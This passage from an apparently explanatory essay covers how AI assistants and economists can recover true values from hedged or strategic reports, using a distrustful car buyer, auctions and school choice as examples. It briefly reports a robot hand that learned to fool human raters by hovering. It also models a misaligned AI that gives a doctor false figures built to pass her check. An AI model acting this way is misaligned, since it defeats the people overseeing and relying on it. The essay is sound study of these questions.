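Biechy and colleagues then let the AI interfere to detect confirmation bias, in which a user explains away the failures of an option she already believes in. The AI makes such an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two almost completely. When the user could leave the option whenever she liked, the same separation took 27 rounds.

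The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. If v is 0, the biased user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. She therefore sees a forced failure exactly as the unbiased user does, and the tie remains. If v is above 0, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate by how much. They also leave open whether long observation without interference could reveal confirmation bias.

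### How far the result applies to hedging

Biechy and colleagues say their model leaves out strategic behaviour, so their theorems do not cover the buyer, but the reasoning behind the tie still applies to her. If she subtracts 3 from every answer and her real limits on three cars are 9, 12 and 15, she gives the same answers as an open buyer whose limits are 6, 9 and 12. Asking about more cars will not distinguish the two buyers, just as observing more choices didn't reveal the fixed bias.

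The remedy doesn't carry over so well to the buyer. Changing the outcomes a user sees can expose a cognitive bias because the bias distorts what she takes in. The buyer takes in information correctly but changes what she tells the assistant, and arranging failures for her would not test that. If she found out that the failures were arranged, she would have good reason to distrust the assistant more. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would lose users' trust, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

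Hedging is in one respect easier to detect than bias, because a deliberate hedge depends on how the AI will use the answer. The AI can change that use and see whether the answer changes. Someone with a fixed bias would misjudge results in the same way however the AI used their answers.

It is harder in another respect, because a person who shades her answers on purpose may notice a test and adapt to it, which doesn't happen with a bias. If her hedging has become a habit, varying the use reveals nothing, just as forced failures reveal nothing when v is 0.

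### The same question at two weights

Suppose the assistant asks the buyer for her limit twice. The first time it says that it will take her answer at face value, a weight of 1. The second time it says that her answer will count for only a fifth, a weight of 0.2, and that the rest of its estimate will come from data on other buyers. She says 6 and then 8.4. With v for her limit and d for her distrust,

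6 = v − 1 × d

8.4 = v − 0.2 × d.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2.4 = 0.8 × d, so her distrust, d, is 3 and her limit is 6 + 3 = 9. An open buyer with a limit of 6 would have said 6 both times.

Changing the stakes has the same effect as changing the weight. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, x = η + mβγ, the stakes m and the weight β appear only as a product, so halving either one halves the hedge. The assistant could therefore reduce hedging by asking when little depends on the answer.

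In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe a single report as "muddled" because it mixes what a person would naturally say with how strongly she games it. They find that when the stakes are higher, the report reveals more about the gaming and less about what she would naturally say. The car formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose buyers' limits have a standard deviation of 1, their distrust has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. At a weight of 1, the variance of their answers is 1 + 4 = 5, and 80% of it comes from distrust. At a weight of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16, and only about 14% comes from distrust.

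The calculation depends mainly on the buyer believing that her second answer carries little weight. She may not believe this, just as she may not believe a promise to ignore her answer. If she thinks there is an even chance that it will get full weight, she acts as if the weight were 0.6 and says 7.2. The assistant, which assumes a weight of 0.2, then calculates a distrust of 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 and a limit of 7.5. The method also fails if she foresees what the assistant will do with the pair of answers, a problem discussed later.

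Her distrust must also stay the same between the two questions, although being asked twice might make her suspicious. And the hedge has to grow in proportion to the weight, which a third question can check. At a weight of 0.6, a buyer who fits the formula says 7.2. Any other answer means that the formula is wrong for her or that she doesn't believe the weights.

Small errors matter more when the weights are close together. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the estimated limit is 1.25 times the second answer minus 0.25 times the first. If she rounds her second answer from 8.4 to 8.5, the estimate rises from 9 to about 9.1. With weights of 1 and 0.8, she would say 6 and 6.6, and the estimated limit is 5 times the second answer minus 4 times the first. Rounding 6.6 to 6.5 lowers the estimate from 9 to 8.5.

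The method recovers her limit more reliably than her distrust. The example fixed the penalty for shading at (report − true value)²/2, but shading may trouble some people more than others. If it troubles her twice as much, a distrust of 6 produces the same answers that a distrust of 3 did before. The two answers still give a limit of 9, but they measure her distrust only relative to her reluctance to shade. To work out how much harm she expects, an assistant also has to know how reluctant she is.

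### Other ways to break the tie

Sometimes nobody can vary the weight, or people won't believe it if somebody does. Researchers then need some other source of information.

One possible way to separate the two is to find a factor that changes what people want but not how much they hedge. Agarwal and Somaini use distance to infer from strategic rankings what the Cambridge parents wanted. They treat submitting a ranking as choosing a lottery ticket that gives a family a certain chance of a place at each school. Other things being equal, a family should want a school more if it lives nearer. By comparing families at different distances, the researchers can measure, in miles, how much parents care about everything else. This assumes that families did not choose their homes because of unobserved tastes for particular schools. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that 83% of children got the school their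 parents ranked first, but only 72% got the one their parents wanted most.

This works because they can also estimate each family's chances from the published rules and the other families' rankings, and so work out how much a family gained by misreporting. Without such knowledge, a factor of this kind may not help, because a known change in value can reveal a hedge that grows with the value but not one that stays the same. Suppose the assistant knows that a voucher raises the buyer's limit by exactly 3, but doesn't know that the limit rises from 9 to 12. If she always subtracts 3, her answer goes from 6 to 9. An open buyer with a limit of 6 would give the same answers, so the assistant can't tell whether she is hedging. If she instead always names two-thirds of her limit, her answer goes from 6 to 8. The assistant can then work out the fraction and divide 6 by two-thirds to get her original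 limit of 9.

Agarwal and Somaini also show that changes in families' chances of admission can reveal their preferences. If a school adds a classroom and tastes stay the same, similar families face different odds in the two years, and the change in their rankings shows how many of them were close to switching. Comparing the two years is like asking people at two weights.

Another approach is to measure people's beliefs directly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because people watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A learning algorithm given their beliefs would attribute their approval to grasping, not hovering. Their model multiplies how strongly a person believes each feature is present by how much she values it,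 then adds up the results to get her feedback. If her beliefs are known and vary enough, her values can be calculated from her feedback. But if she always believes two features are present to the same degree, her feedback reveals only their combined value to her.

Those beliefs are about what the AI has done, while the buyer's are about what it will do with her answer, but the logic is similar. If somebody established that her distrust was 3, the assistant could add 3 to her answer. But she may also hedge when asked about her distrust, especially if the assistant asks. Someone independent may get franker answers. Agarwal and Somaini mention that Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed families in New Haven about their chances of admission and used the replies instead of assuming what the families believed.

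To find the buyer's limit, the assistant needs only her total distrust, but it is harder to separate how likely she thinks it is that the assistant serves the seller from how much that would harm her. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, starts from the fact that ordinary choices cannot reveal how likely a person thinks something is unless one assumes that her payoffs don't depend on whether it is true. The buyer's payoffs do depend on it, because revealing her limit harms her more if the assistant serves the seller. Tsakas therefore adds a second event that doesn't matter to her once she knows the truth about the first. For the buyer, this might be whether the assistant's maker appears on a list of firms that dealers pay. Her choices can then reveal how likely she thinks the second event is if the assistant serves the seller and if it doesn't, and Tsakas uses this to work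 out her belief about the first event.

The assistant can also break the tie if it learns some of her true values. Suppose the buyer says her limit is 6 and later pays 8.5 for a car. Her limit was at least 8.5, so she understated it by at least 2.5. If she also walks away from a similar car at 9.5, and wasn't just bargaining, she understated it by less than 3.5. The assistant could then add about 3 to her next answer, provided she hedges the same way again.

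Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, rely on the same condition, since their method requires people to plan in the same way on similar tasks. Their learner first observed simulated people on tasks where it knew what they wanted, and learned how they turned wishes into actions. It then used this to infer their wishes on other tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network used to approximate the planner was so inexact that it lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases. The buyer's case is easier in one way, because the formula leaves only one number to learn and doesn't need a neural network, but this helps only if the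 formula describes her.

Records of what people said and later did are most useful when both come from the same people. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) proves that such matched records can show how people would choose on average under given conditions, even if their stated answers are biased in an unknown way. If the statements come from one group and the actions from another, the data generally give only a range for that average. The proof requires the stated answers to contain enough information to recover the hidden tastes behind the actions. One answer of 6 from each buyer would not be enough, because it mixes her limit with her distrust, but several answers from each buyer at different weights might be.

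## Working back from a hedged report to the value behind it

Economists have been correcting strategic reports since the early 1990s, mostly in auctions and school admissions. They usually can't ask people the same question at two weights, so they work backwards from the reports they have. First they model what each person thought would follow from every report she could have made. Then they look for the values that would make her actual report her best choice. With enough people, they can estimate how values vary across the group.

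For the car buyer, the first two steps amount to adding her distrust of 3 back to her answer of 6. The hard part is learning what she believes. Economists studying auctions found a way to learn what bidders believe without asking them.

### Sealed bids

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A bidder would gain nothing by bidding her full value, even if she won, so she bids less. A lower bid increases her profit if she wins but makes winning less likely, so her best bid depends on how her rivals bid.

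Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, proved that the bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of values without assuming anything about its shape. They consider bidders who each know what the object is worth to them and whose values are independent.

Write v for a bidder's value, b for her bid and n for the number of bidders. G(b) is the probability that any one rival bids less than b. The density g(b) is the rate at which G rises as b rises, so it is high where many bids cluster. She wins if all n − 1 rivals bid less than she does, so her expected profit is

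(v − b) × G(b)^(n−1).

If she raises her bid slightly, she pays more whenever she wins, which costs her G(b)^(n−1) for each unit of the increase. She also beats some rivals she would have lost to, which gains her (v − b) × (n − 1) × G(b)^(n−2) × g(b). At her best bid the two are equal. Dividing both by G(b)^(n−2) gives

(v − b) × (n − 1) × g(b) = G(b), so v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) × g(b)).

The fraction is the amount she shaded. It shrinks when she has more rivals or when many of them bid close to what she bid, because a slightly lower bid is then more likely to lose her the auction.

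Suppose there are two bidders, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half her value, so bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A bid of 0.3 beats 60% of rival bids, so G(0.3) = 0.6, and the density is 2 throughout. The formula gives

v = 0.3 + 0.6 / (1 × 2) = 0.6.

Comparing it with nearby bids confirms that 0.3 is the best bid for someone with a value of 0.6. It wins 60% of the time and earns 0.3 when it does, for an expected profit of 0.18. A bid of 0.25 earns 0.35 but wins only 50% of the time, and a bid of 0.35 wins 70% of the time but earns only 0.25, so each has an expected profit of 0.175.

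An analyst can estimate G and g from the record of bids alone, without knowing that values are evenly spread or that people bid half of them. The method of Guerre and colleagues does this first, uses the result to turn each bid into an estimated value, and then estimates the distribution of values from those estimates. The analyst does need to know how many people were bidding. With three bidders and the same spread of values, equilibrium bids are two-thirds of value, so a bid of 0.3 corresponds to a value of only 0.45.

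The auction formula has the same form as the car buyer's, in which true value equals the report plus weight times distrust. In both cases, the analyst adds back an amount that depends on what the person expected. A bidder has expectations about her rivals' bids, which the analyst can look up. If those expectations are accurate, the analyst can infer them from the recorded bids.

Sellers can use this result to set a minimum price. Hortaçsu and Perrigne (2021), in *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions*, give the standard rule for the most profitable one, p = V₀ + (1 − F(p))/f(p), where V₀ is the object's value to the seller, F(p) is the share of bidders with values below p, and f is the density of values. In the two-bidder example, the rule gives a minimum price of 0.5 if the object is worth nothing to the seller. A seller who mistook the bids for values would set it at 0.25 and earn about 0.375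 per auction instead of 0.417. The car buyer fears this use of her answer, and bidders who foresee it may shade their bids further, as a later section discusses.

### Checking the estimates against known values

Researchers can rarely check these estimates, because nobody else knows what an object was worth to a real bidder. But in laboratory auctions, experimenters assign each bidder a value. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, took bids from a 1989 experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, estimated the values behind them under four models of bidding, and compared the estimates with the assigned values.

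The standard method came quite close to bidders' true values once it was changed to let bidders differ in how they bid and to assume that their rivals know this. Bajari and Hortacsu say they discovered the improvement by accident and that it isn't obvious why laboratory subjects should differ in this way. One possibility they suggest is that some people get a thrill from winning. They also warn that real auctions have higher stakes and more hidden differences between bidders.

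Another of their models allows for dislike of risk. Laboratory subjects tend to bid more than the standard theory predicts, and one explanation is that they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. If a bidder values a profit of x at x^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

v = b + θ × G(b) / ((n − 1) × g(b)).

At θ = 1 this is the original formula. At θ = 0.5, the same bid of 0.3 in the same record of bids implies a value of 0.45 instead of 0.6. The analyst therefore has to know how bidders feel about risk as well as what they expect, much as the assistant needs a measure of the buyer's reluctance to shade to work out how much harm she expects. Bajari and Hortacsu chose an experiment in which the number of bidders varied, because some of their models can't be estimated otherwise. Varying the number of bidders serves the same purpose as asking the car buyer at two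 different weights.

A third model drops the assumption that bidders know how their rivals bid and instead has them estimate it from the bids they saw in earlier rounds. The analyst therefore has to reconstruct what each bidder had seen before bidding. This was possible in the experiment because subjects learned their opponents' bids after every auction, but many public buyers announce only the winning bid or a rough summary.

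Kasberger (2022), in *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty*, assumes that bidders know even less. They know only the number of bidders, the lowest and highest bids that rivals might make, and the average winning bid. Many patterns of bidding fit those facts, so a bidder can't calculate her chance of winning. For each possible bid, she considers how much worse it could turn out than the bid she would have made had she known the true pattern, and she chooses the bid with the smallest worst-case shortfall. An analyst can still infer her value from her bid with only a few summary figures.

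Kasberger tested this on Californian highway contracts, where the lowest bid wins and a firm's hidden value is its cost. He predicted the bids in auctions with a given number of bidders, using costs estimated from auctions with other numbers of bidders. His models predicted the bids at least as well as the standard one. The version based on the average winning bid did best when all the bidders were large corporations, and a version based on the average of all bids did best when all were small. So this kind of correction can work even when bidders aren't perfectly informed, but the analyst still needs a fairly good idea of what they know, which may differ from one group to another.

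### A ranking as a lottery ticket

A family applying to schools submits a ranking, which contains less detail than a bid. Agarwal and Somaini treat each ranking as a lottery ticket and assume that a family picks the ticket worth most to it.

Suppose school A admits half of the children who rank it first, and school B admits every child who ranks it first but has no places left for those who rank it second. A child who gets into neither school gets an outcome worth zero. If A is worth a to the family and B is worth b, ranking A first is worth a/2 on average, and ranking B first is worth b. A family that ranks B first is therefore showing that

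b ≥ a/2.

If A is worth 10 to a family, the family will rank B first whenever B is worth more than 5. Families that value B at between 5 and 10 therefore rank it first even though they prefer A, so a ranking with B first can't be taken at face value. Ranking A first shows more than a preference for A, because only families that value A at least twice as much as B will take the risk.

The threshold depends on the rules. If B also had room for 60% of the children who ranked it second, a family that ranked A first would get a/2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × b, and ranking B first would show that b is at least 71% of a. If B always had room, the threshold would be 100%, and families would rank their preferred school first.

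For any number of schools, let L(R) be the list of admission chances that come with ranking R, and v the list of what each school is worth to the family. Multiplying each chance by the matching value and adding up the results gives the value of the ticket, v · L(R). A family that submits R shows that

v · L(R) ≥ v · L(R′) for every other ranking R′ it could have submitted.

Families in Cambridge could submit 1,885 different rankings, so each choice produces 1,884 such inequalities. Together, these narrow a family's values to a region but don't determine them exactly.

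Agarwal and Somaini first used the published rules to estimate the chances of admission that came with each ranking. They had only about 2,100 applicants over the five years, barely more than the number of possible rankings, so they couldn't count how often each ranking had succeeded. They drew a random set of applications from the records, gave each child a lottery number, ran the admissions procedure, and noted the priority a child needed to get into each school. After repeating this 1,000 times, they could work out the chances for any ranking, including rankings nobody had submitted.

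Families had reason to be careful. Among children who paid for their own lunch, those who ranked the popular Graham & Parks school first got in 22% of the time on average, and those who ranked it second had practically no chance. At King Open, children who ranked the school first always got in, and those who ranked it second got in 89% of the time.

Agarwal and Somaini then estimate what families want. They assume that a school's value to a family depends on characteristics such as the language the family speaks at home, falls with distance, and includes a personal taste that follows a bell curve. A computer program draws values for each family that satisfy that family's inequalities, adjusts the general pattern to fit those values, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. Agarwal and Somaini measure how much families like a school by the extra miles they would travel to attend it.

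### What changed in Cambridge

Agarwal and Somaini ran the analysis under several assumptions about how families choose their rankings. The table shows how much more, in miles, families valued Graham & Parks than the average school. The last column compares the Cambridge rules with deferred acceptance, in which schools hold applications provisionally until every child's choices have been considered. Under this system, a child who ranks a school second loses no priority there, and no family can gain by misreporting. Positive numbers mean the average family would do better under deferred acceptance.

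| Assumption about families | Graham & Parks, paying for lunch | Graham & Parks, free or cheaper lunch | Gain from deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rank sincerely | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| They know their true chances | 1.93 | −0.20 | −0.078 |
| They go by last year's chances | 1.89 | −0.19 | −0.032 |
| They don't know that chances differ by priority and lunch status | 1.85 | 0.47 | −0.035 |

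Among families who paid for lunch, treating rankings as true preferences makes Graham & Parks look less attractive than it was. Many of these families wanted it but gave their first rank to a school more likely to admit their child. All three strategic models correct for this by a similar amount.

The other families' results depend much more on what they believed. Graham & Parks rejected none of their children in a typical year. If the families knew this, they had no reason to avoid the school, and the low number of applications would mean that they disliked it. If they didn't know, some may have liked the school but avoided it because they wrongly thought it was hard to get into. The estimate of −0.20 is imprecise (standard error 0.33), but the same rankings lead to different conclusions depending on what the families knew. Families who made this mistake resemble a car buyer who hedges with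 an honest assistant, since both are responding to an obstacle that doesn't exist.

In the model in which families know their true chances, 83% of children got the school their parents ranked first, but only 72% got the one their parents wanted most. The gap was mostly among families who paid for lunch, for whom the figures were 79% and 65%. For the other families, they were 92% and 89%. A school district that judged its success by how many children got the school their parents ranked first would overestimate it most for the families who faced the most competition.

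Taken at face value, the rankings favor deferred acceptance over the Cambridge rules, but allowing for strategy reverses that conclusion. The face-value reading suggests that about half of children had at least five schools they would prefer to being left without a place, while the strategic models suggest that about half had at most two. Deferred acceptance places more children in their fourth and fifth choices, which is a large advantage only if families want those schools. The Cambridge rules also tend to give popular schools to the families who want them most, because other families don't risk ranking them first. The advantage of the Cambridge rules is small, at 0.08 miles for the average child if families know their chances, and 0.03 miles, which is not clearly different from zero, if they go by last year's.

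Agarwal and Somaini's estimate that about a third of families ranked sincerely, even when another ranking would have served them better, comes from another version of the model, which mixes sincere and strategic families. The estimated sincere share is 38% among families who paid for lunch and 32% among the rest. Agarwal and Somaini had to assume that sincere and strategic families want the same kinds of schools, because rankings alone can't show who was sincere. Almost any ranking is the best choice for some set of values. They prove that this holds whenever moving a school up the list improves a child's chances there and each school listed offers some chance of a place. In Cambridge, 97% of rankings were the best choice for some set of values, but this is weak evidence for the model because people who ranked schools carelessly would have passed the test almost as easily.

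### When the analyst has the beliefs wrong

Suppose the family choosing between A and B values A at 10 and B at 6. If it knows that A admits half of those who rank it first, it ranks B first, because 6 is more than 5. If it mistakenly thinks that A admits 80%, it ranks A first, because 8 is more than 6. An analyst who assumes that the family knew the true chance would then wrongly conclude that it values B at 5 at most. An analyst who took the ranking at face value would conclude only that the family prefers A, which is true.

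Such mistakes can change the answer to a policy question. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) surveyed families in New Haven and showed that their beliefs about their admission chances differed from the true chances and helped to predict which schools they ranked. They then built these beliefs into a model of families' choices and found that a switch to deferred acceptance would make families better off. An analyst who assumed that families knew their chances would have concluded that the switch would make them worse off.

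The results in Cambridge and New Haven don't contradict each other, because the two cities have different rules and families. However, Agarwal and Somaini had no survey of what the Cambridge families believed. Two of their models allow for mistaken beliefs, and the advantage of the Cambridge rules shrinks in both, but each assumes that every family makes the same kind of mistake. Their later review, *Revealed Preference Analysis of School Choice Models* (2019), advises that researchers may need to collect more information when they doubt that people's beliefs are accurate.

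### Assuming less and learning less

Some methods avoid the problem by not assuming that people report optimally. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the lottery-ticket approach and three others. One treats rankings as truthful, one uses only the final placements, and one assumes only that families avoid plainly bad rankings. The survey also discusses how to choose among the four, since no method suits every school system.

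Li and Mourifié (2025), in *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, object that the lottery-ticket approach expects too much of students, who must predict what everyone else will do and respond perfectly. They cite evidence that students make clear mistakes even when the best strategy is simple. Using only the final placements avoids this assumption. If a student's scores were high enough for programmes 4, 5 and 6, and she ended up in 4, the analyst infers that she prefers 4 to the other two. He can't tell how she compares 5 with 6, or what she thinks of the programmes she couldn't get into. Li and Mourifié combine placements with modest assumptions about how students draw up their lists, such as that they avoid clearly inferior lists of the programmes they think they can get into. The result is a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of programmes.

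Bertanha, Luflade and Mourifié (2023), in *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences*, show how much can depend on these assumptions. They studied university admissions in Chile, where in 2010 about 88,000 students could each list up to eight of 1,092 programmes. They estimated how getting into one programme instead of another affects the chance of graduating, among students who truly prefer the first. Their weakest assumption is that students may leave out programmes they like but list the rest in their true order. With this assumption alone, the estimated range for the effect was usually too wide to be much use. Their strongest assumption adds that students who listed fewer than eight programmes listed every one they wanted, and this made the ranges narrow.

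They also found evidence against taking the lists at face value. If every student told the truth, the strongest assumption would also hold, and estimates that treat the lists as truthful should fall inside its ranges. Many fell outside, even though 80% of students listed fewer than eight programmes, which people often take as a sign that those students had no reason to be strategic.

Auction researchers make a similar trade-off. Hortaçsu and Perrigne describe a method that Haile and Tamer developed in 2003 for open auctions, in which people keep raising their bids. It assumes only that bidders never bid more than the object is worth to them and never let a rival win at a price they would have been willing to beat. If a bidder stops at 6, the object then sells to a rival for 8, and the smallest allowed raise is 0.5, the object was worth between 6 and 8.5 to her. Researchers can find this range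 without working out what she believed about the other bidders.

The assistant can read the car buyer's answer of 6 in the same way. If it assumes only that she never names a limit above her real one, it learns that her limit is at least 6. If it also assumes that she expects full weight and that her distrust is between 2 and 4, it can place her limit between 8 and 10. The second range is much more useful, but only if the assumption about her distrust is right.

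### What an AI assistant would need

To use these methods in full, an assistant needs to know the rule that connects reports to outcomes. Agarwal and Somaini's review assumes that the analyst knows the admission rules and each child's priority, and Hortaçsu and Perrigne name clear rules as one reason auctions suit this kind of work. A simple buying assistant could follow an equally clear rule, such as giving the stated limit a weight of 1. An assistant built on a language model probably has no such formula, because the effect of one answer may depend on the rest of the conversation. Its developers could measure the average effect by changing the answer and rerunning the conversation. But the buyer hasn't seen those tests, so she shades her answer according to the weight she imagines it carries.

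Developers of popular assistants can easily find many comparable people to study, perhaps far more car buyers than Cambridge had applicants. The buyers' answers are harder to compare than bids or rankings, though, because they come from free conversation. Each bid in an auction also helps researchers estimate the competition the other bidders faced. But a million buyers' answers would show only how limits minus distrust vary, very precisely, and not whether any of those buyers had good reason to distrust the assistant.

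The assistant mainly lacks a way to measure the buyer's beliefs. Economists without a survey usually assume that people's beliefs are accurate and calculate them from the records. An honest assistant that did this would set the buyer's distrust to zero, because a buyer with accurate beliefs would know that it doesn't serve the seller. It would then take her answer of 6 at face value and miss the hedge.

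The assistant could instead assume that she knows how common dishonest assistants are but can't tell whether hers is one. If 60% of assistants really served sellers, her distrust of 3 would be accurate, and the correction would give 9. But nobody publishes such a percentage, and buyers may not know it any better than the New Haven families knew their chances of admission.

The remaining option is to ask people, as Kapor and colleagues did, preferably through somebody with no stake in the sale. Suppose an independent survey found that the distrust of similar buyers ranged from 1 to 5. If this buyer expects her answer to be given full weight, her answer of 6 would put her limit between 7 and 11. To narrow that range, the assistant would need a closer estimate of her own distrust.

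## What hedging reveals about beliefs regarding the assistant

So far, the buyer's distrust has explained why her answer differs from her limit. That distrust is also a belief about the assistant, and her answer gives evidence of it. If the assistant expected a number higher than 6, it can revise its estimates of both the most she would pay and how much she distrusts it.

People routinely infer both desires and beliefs from the same behavior. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 16 participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, he can see a Korean food truck from his office. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and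 had wrongly expected a Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the animation.

Baker and colleagues also wrote a program that compares many combinations of beliefs and desires and gives more weight to those that would make the student's path sensible. Across 73 scenes, its estimates correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a simpler version, which assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A learner that ignores what people believe is therefore likely to do worse at judging what they want. The student was fictional, though, so these correlations measure only agreement with human observers. *AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the work with a system that proposes its own model of a person's mind, adjusts it, and then reasons backwards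 from her behaviour.

### Dividing a low answer between two causes

Suppose the assistant knows that buyers' limits average 10 and their distrust averages 3. Limits and distrust are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. At full weight, each buyer names her limit minus her distrust, so the average answer is 7. This buyer says 6, which is 1 below average.

The buyer's answer of 6 is 1 below the average of 7, so her limit must be lower than average, her distrust higher, or both. Let x be how far her limit falls below the average of 10 and y how far her distrust rises above the average of 3, so that x + y = 1. Large departures from the average are rare on a bell curve, so the most likely pair is the one with the smallest x² + y². That sum is 1 if either cause accounts for the whole difference, but 0.5 if each accounts for half. The assistant therefore estimates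 a limit of 9.5 and a distrust of 3.5. With bell curves, these are also the averages among all buyers who say 6.

Now let distrust have a standard deviation of 2. High distrust is then less surprising, and the quantity to minimise becomes x² + (y/2)². Replacing y with 1 − x gives x² + (1 − x)²/4, which is smallest where 2x = (1 − x)/2, at x = 0.2. The estimated limit is 9.8 and the estimated distrust 3.8, so distrust accounts for four-fifths of the shortfall. In general, at full weight,

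share due to distrust = variance of distrust / (variance of limits + variance of distrust).

That is 1/(1 + 1) in the first case and 4/(1 + 4) in the second. As before, distrust accounts for less when the weight is lower.

This buyer's real limit is 9 and her real distrust is 3, so both estimates in the first pair are 0.5 too high. The two errors are always equal because her answer determines the difference between limit and distrust. If the assistant later learns her true limit, it can correct both estimates by the same amount. Until then it remains quite unsure, because her answer reduces the standard deviation of its estimate of her limit from 1 to about 0.7 in the first case, and only to about 0.9 in the second.

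The division depends entirely on the averages and spreads the assistant starts with. Buyers' answers alone can't supply these, for the reasons given in the discussion of identification, so they have to come from surveys or records of what people later paid.

The assumption that limits and distrust are unrelated matters just as much. Buyers with more to spend may distrust the assistant more, since they have more to lose if it serves the seller. Suppose distrust again has a standard deviation of 2, and its correlation with limits is 0.5. The assistant should then leave its estimate of her limit at 10 and raise its estimate of her distrust to 4. A low answer no longer suggests a low limit, because buyers with higher limits also tend to be more distrustful, which lowers their answers. If the correlation is any stronger, a lower answer should make the assistant raise its estimate of her limit.

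High trust can hide people's values too. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) model a person who searches a series of sites for threats. At each site, a robot recommends either using an armoured escort, which is safe but slow, or going in without one. With a probability equal to her trust, t, she simply follows the recommendation. Otherwise she tends to choose by her own priorities, and p is the chance that her own choice matches the recommendation:

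P(she follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t) × p.

Suppose the robot recommends the escort, and p is 0.9 for someone who cares mainly about safety and 0.1 for someone who cares mainly about speed. At a trust of 0.2, the first person follows the recommendation 92% of the time and the second 28%, so agreement is good evidence that someone cares about safety. At a trust of 0.8, the figures are 98% and 82%, so agreement is only weak evidence. Bhat and colleagues' robot doesn't have to infer both trust and values from a single action, because people also tell it how much they trust it as they go.

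### Working back from what people disclose

People can also hedge by withholding information. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* works out how much a decision-maker should disclose to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. An observer can reverse this reasoning and treat how much a person discloses as a clue to what she believes about the AI.

In an example from their September 2025 draft, Fudenberg and Liang consider a risky treatment that would succeed for 40% of patients and fail for 60%. Suppose a doctor deciding whom to treat gains 1 point for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats wrongly, and gets 0 for each she leaves alone. She can let the AI see a further attribute of the patients, and it then reports how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. She treats every group in which the AI reports that at least half need it. She can only check that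 the AI's figures add up to the 40% she already knows.

If she discloses nothing, she is at what Fudenberg and Liang call the distrust point. Fewer than half of her patients need treatment, so she treats nobody and scores 0, whatever the AI's motives.

At the trust point, she discloses an attribute that splits patients 40/60. In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and her average score is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false figures pass her check. She treats the 60% group, none of whom need treatment, and her average score is −0.6.

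At the hedge point, she discloses an attribute that separates slightly less than 20% of patients from the rest. A misaligned AI can no longer get the larger group treated, because it would have to report that at least half of that group, more than 40% of all patients, need treatment. It can mislead her only about the small group, so she scores about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

Let α be the weight the person gives to the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that one can read α as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

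| What she discloses | Best case | Worst case | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (distrust point) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute of almost 20% of patients (hedge point) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4α |
| An attribute of 40% of patients (trust point) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 − α |

The trust point is best if α is below 1/3, the hedge point if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the distrust point if it is above 1/2. An observer who sees her disclose the 20% attribute can infer that she puts the chance that the AI isn't aligned between 1/3 and 1/2.

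The inference gives a range, whose accuracy depends on how well the observer knows the doctor's stakes. If a wrong treatment lost her 2 points instead of 1, she would disclose nothing once α passed 1/3. A doctor who withholds everything may think that misalignment is likely, or that it is fairly unlikely but very harmful. The car buyer's distrust also combines probability and damage.

An observer also has to know what other safeguards the decision-maker has. In a June 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Liang let her fix how many patients the AI may select and limit how informative its inputs can be, and the hedge point disappears. In one example, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients and she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted inputs, she does best not to use the AI. But if she restricts the inputs so that the treatment would help at least a third of any group the AI singles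 out, and lets it select one patient in six, she scores 1/6 at best and −1/18 at worst, for a weighted score of 1/36. So she discloses something even though she gives the worst case more than half the weight, whereas the doctor in the 40/60 example disclosed nothing at that weight. An observer who overlooked her safeguards would think she trusted the AI more than she does.

The order in which a doctor stops relying on the AI is also informative. The revision gives an example with three age groups, in which the treatment would help 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As her worry grows, she stops relying on the AI for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest, because she can limit the damage best where the success rate is close to one-half. If she used the AI for her oldest patients but not her youngest, worry about misalignment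 would be a poor explanation.

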